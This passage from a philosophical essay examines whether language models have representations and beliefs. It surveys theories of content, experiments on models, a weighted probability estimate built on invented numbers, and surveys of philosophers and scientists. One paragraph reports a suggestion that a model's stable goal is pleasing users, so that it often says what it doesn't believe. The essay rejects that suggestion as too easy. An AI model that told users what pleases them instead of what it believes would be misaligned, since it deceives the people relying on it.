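The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply this method to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They ask whether a model's internal states represent the world and, separately, whether the model is disposed to act as something with beliefs and desires would. They collect five conditions for representation from the main theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The internal states must carry information about the world, affect the output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

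The Othello network is their main example for the first two conditions. For reasoning, they cite a 2023 study in which Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick. In one story, Jane makes the object to wipe up a spill and John later uses it to wipe up another. The researchers varied details of the stories and asked whether the object was a mop. GPT-4's answers, like people's, depended more on the object's structure and how John used it than on why Jane had made it. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had an internal model of causes, because they had looked only at its answers.

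Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, and examined how it worked inside. At first the network memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding by moving around it, and the memorized answers disappeared.

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for structure comes partly from a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with examples that gave the direction of the 1. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, GPT-3 could also identify south and west, and it could adapt when the researchers rotated the grids. It could similarly go from examples of reds to the numerical codes for blues. As evidence for selection, Goldstein and Levinstein point to training. They think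 it makes no difference that training updates, unlike mutations, aren't random, since evolution and training both favour whatever works.

Goldstein and Levinstein have shown that these five conditions don't rule language models out. Meeting all five doesn't yet show that the models represent anything, because most of the conditions are meant to be necessary, not sufficient. Goldstein and Levinstein also say that structure alone can't determine what a state is about.

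The agreement also depends on which requirements they chose. The probes that read the Othello board made a few mistakes, which a lenient condition about information allows but Dretske's does not. Fodor's asymmetric dependence, his answer to the problem of error, isn't one of the five conditions. Causal theories like his come up mainly in their reply to the objection that a model trained on text has no contact with the world. They appeal to the indirect link through human writers, and add that causal theories have to allow indirect links anyway, since a barometer can represent a coming storm only because falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They are right that some indirect links must count, but this doesn't show that a chain through millions of writers is the right kind.

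They also set aside theories on which aboutness is a basic feature of the world or comes from consciousness, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could satisfy them. So the remaining theories agree partly because the ones most likely to disagree were left out.

### Dispositions to act

Beliefs and desires also have to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider two views of what this requires. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson judge by behaviour, while representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske also require internal states with the right content and causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive under either view.

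One reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that most of them only produce text. One reply is that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. Another reply draws on a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, who had chatbots play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. One chatbot made higher offers if it had already played the player who receives them. This suggests planning, but economists have written a great deal about the ultimatum game, so the chatbot may have learned the pattern from their work.

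They think the most serious threat is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any lasting goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, much as Chalmers later proposed. This helps only if behaviour is stable within a conversation. Gervais and Nay's programming agent is some evidence that it can be, since it kept to its goal through 50 trials full of faults. The second reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says what it doesn't believe. This reply is too easy, since almost any answer might please somebody. It would explain the changes in behaviour only if someone could predict them from what each user wants.

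Another objection starts from Grace Helton's argument that believing something requires being able to give it up in response to contrary evidence. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations change as it reads new evidence in a conversation, so it could have temporary beliefs even if its stored information can't change.

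They expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Even so, it isn't clear what to look for. Beliefs may require the model to mark some claims internally as true and others as false. Several researchers have reported finding such a distinction, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that the studies are flawed.

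*AI Wellbeing* uses the same method for language agents. On a theory associated with David Lewis, beliefs are whatever states fit common-sense truisms about belief. Designers intend the agents' stored sentences to function as those truisms describe, so the agents qualify as having beliefs almost directly. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is less favourable to the agents because it defines belief partly by dispositions to have certain experiences. The paper expresses doubt that there is good reason to include those dispositions. Here too, the theories agree more if one leaves out consciousness.

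*Representation in large language models* argues by elimination instead. It argues that a popular way of explaining the models' behaviour without representations fails in some key cases, and concludes that representations are the only viable alternative. It takes no position on what the models represent. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that the models' states represent the world, and asks how one state leads to the next. It rejects the premise that whatever thinks must be rational, because a bad inference is still an inference. It argues that language models, if they think at all, probably think by association, the way "salt" may bring "pepper" to mind. If so, erratic behaviour could be evidence that they don't reason without being evidence that they don't think.

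### A weighted estimate

When the theories disagree about a system, one can weight each theory by how likely it is to be true. If wᵢ is the weight of theory i, and pᵢ is the chance that the system qualifies if that theory is true, the chance that its states are about something is

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the system qualifies | Product |
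|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| Function | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 |
| Structure | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 |
| Consciousness | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Interpretation | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| None of these | 0.15 | unknown | 0 to 0.150 |

The total is 0.53 if the system would fail on the unknown theory, and 0.68 if it would qualify.

Moving weight from one theory to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between their chances. Among the five named theories, that difference is largest between interpretation and consciousness, so moving 0.10 from the first to the second lowers the total from 0.53 to 0.45. Moving 0.10 from causal connection to function lowers it only to 0.52. Someone who gives consciousness a weight of 0.60, and reduces the others in proportion, gets a total of 0.30, or up to 0.37. Two people who agree on every fact about the machine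 can therefore reach very different estimates by weighting the theories differently.

More experiments would help only up to a point. If researchers learned everything they wanted to know about the system, and it definitely qualified on every named theory except the consciousness theory, the total would be 0.70, or up to 0.85. Raising it further would require evidence that the machine is conscious or reasons to give that theory less weight.

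The formula also assumes that exactly one theory is true. If causal connection and function are each sufficient for aboutness, the system needs only one of them, and the total is too low. The probabilities in the formula must also all concern the same question. Being easy to interpret as an agent is evidence about beliefs, while carrying information is at most evidence about internal states, so a total that mixes the two doesn't measure anything in particular.

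### Theories that can be wrong together

European settlers in Australia gave the name "magpie" to a black-and-white bird that is not closely related to the European magpie. A visitor who consulted several European field guides might make the same mistake with each of them, because they all describe the same European birds. The guides' agreement would therefore be weak evidence about an Australian bird.

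Philosophers likewise developed their theories of content by thinking about people, frogs and other animals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that language models are highly organized but did not evolve biologically, so theories based on evolution raise much the same question about them as about Swampman. One answer is to treat training as a kind of selection, but this extends those theories to a case their supporters didn't have in mind.

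Agreement among theories is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five theories has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly implying that a certain machine represents things. If the errors are independent, all five will be wrong together in only about one case in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If the errors all result from one false assumption, all five will be wrong together 30 per cent of the time. The five conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein tested do share the assumption that one can explain aboutness in physical terms without first explaining consciousness, which Mendelovici and Bourget doubt.

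Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, suggests another shared assumption. Wu argues that the leading theories can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything, because at some point each relies on concepts that apply only to a system already organized to represent. This is a doubtful criticism of teleosemantics, because natural selection can produce functions in creatures whose ancestors represented nothing.

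Wu's distinction between representing and "statistical encoding" is more useful. A state encodes patterns in data if it summarizes them in a form the system can work with. To represent in Wu's sense, the system must also use the state in a way that depends on what the state is about, and must be able to be wrong by its own standards, not just an observer's. A state that merely encoded patterns could still meet all of Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions except the one about reasoning, since it could carry information, affect the output, mirror a structure and result from selection.

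If a theory implies that the signal that makes a frog snap is about flies, then a language model that meets the theory's condition has states that are about things in at least the same way. That would refute the claim that nothing inside a machine could be about anything. But a condition that is sufficient for the frog's signal may not be sufficient for thoughts the frog doesn't have, such as wondering whether there will be flies tomorrow.

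### How divided the experts are

Philosophers' opinions are one possible source for the weights. In October and November 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the PhilPapers survey (23 per cent) completed it. About 720 answered a question about what intentionality depends on, and they could endorse more than one answer.

| Basis of intentionality | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
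| Causal or teleological | 34.7% |
| Interpretational | 15.1% |
| Primitive (not explained by anything else) | 13.7% |
| Phenomenal | 12.6% |
| Inferential | 9.5% |
| Other | 22.3% |

No answer has a majority. Suppose we scale these figures to add up to 1, use them as weights, and keep the invented chances. If we treat "inferential" as structure, give "causal or teleological" a chance of 0.65, and count "primitive" and "other" as unknown, the total is between 0.42 and 0.75. This range is more than twice as wide as before.

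The survey also asked about Searle's room. Of about 1,030 philosophers who answered, 67.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.8 per cent "understands", and the rest gave other answers. When the organizers corrected for respondents' gender and specialities, the figures changed by no more than two percentage points.

This result doesn't show that two-thirds of respondents reject the idea of thinking machines. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the full wording as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" It is unclear whether "Chinese room" refers to the man or the whole system, the distinction on which the systems reply depends. The question doesn't mention language models either, and ChatGPT appeared two years after the survey. Someone can also deny that the room understands and still think that a machine could, as the Churchlands did. In the same survey,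 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, found no widely accepted view among brain scientists of what makes neural activity a representation, though he adds that this hasn't hindered research. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation". Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

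Participants read short descriptions of brain recordings made while people looked at pictures, for example of faces. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the brain activity represented the picture, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it. Each of four studies tested one feature that might matter:

- whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area
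- whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses
- whether it merely correlated with faces or also contributed to a larger network
- whether people would call it an error when an area that responds to faces responded once to a house

A very large majority in all three groups agreed that cognition involves representations. But when the neuroscientists and psychologists had to say whether a particular pattern of brain activity represented a face, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Most individual answers were near the middle too. Both groups were more willing to say that the brain responded to the face, processed it or carried information about it. Neither the scale of the activity nor its role in a network made a detectable difference to whether they called it a representation. Psychologists were more willing to call it one if it occurred only in response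 to faces, but the effect among neuroscientists was too small to be clear.

The last study is the most awkward for philosophers, who generally agree that anything that represents can also misrepresent. The neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area misrepresented the house as a face, while the philosophers were less reluctant to say it did. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientific concept of representation seems imprecise, and that scientists should either reform it or stop using it.

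Richmond (2023), in a commentary of the same title, calls the experiments revealing but objects that their design doesn't suit their purpose and that the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. A neutral answer also may not show that a concept is imprecise, because a careful neuroscientist may want to know more than a short description provides. But the third study provided more information, and this made no difference to how neuroscientists used "represents".

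These results matter for machines because researchers use the same word for what they find inside language models. Surveys can show that researchers use it without agreed criteria and that anyone certain of one theory of content has many informed opponents, but not which theory is true. Even when a large majority of philosophers agree, their judgments aren't independent, because they read the same papers and teach the same examples.

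### Whether there is a fact to find

Perhaps the experts disagree because there is no fact for them to be right about. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued for something like this in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and who wants to know whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". She could point to two parts of one rabbit and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but first she has to decide which of their expressions means "the same". If she translates that expression as "part of the same animal as", then "undetached rabbit part" still fits. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact to make one of them right. He thought this was true of our own language too.

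If Quine was right, there is no single answer to whether a person's thought is about horses, images of horses or the word "horse", so it may be a mistake to demand one for a model's state. But some answers are still better than others, since no sensible translation makes "gavagai" mean "Napoleon". So there could be a fact about whether a state represents something even if there is no exact fact about what it represents. Quine himself went further. He agreed with Brentano that talk of aboutness can't be reduced to physical terms, and concluded that it has no place in serious science.

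Eliminativists say that beliefs and desires don't exist. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday talk of them is a theory that has made little progress since the ancient Greeks and explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemists replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape from burning things. A common objection is that he refutes himself, because he seems to believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland compared this to arguing that vital spirit must exist because anyone without it would be dead and couldn't deny it. The objection assumes the theory in dispute, since an eliminativist expects a better theory to explain what he is doing when he makes a claim.

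That is a good answer to the charge of self-refutation, but it doesn't show that eliminativism is true. Everyday psychology still predicts people's behaviour better than neuroscience does. In the 2020 survey, only 3.5 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that beliefs and similar states don't exist. Churchland's argument also leaves open whether machines can represent the world. He thought that brains do so through patterns of activity, and a neural network might too.

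In the weighted example, the possibility that there is no fact of the matter must be part of the 0.15 assigned to "none of these". If we assign it 0.05, the chance of a "yes" is between 0.53 and 0.63, and the chance of a "no" is between 0.32 and 0.42. Eliminativism about beliefs implies a definite "no" to whether a language model has beliefs, so it isn't part of that 0.05. But it also implies that people have no beliefs, so it doesn't support the view that people have beliefs and machines don't.
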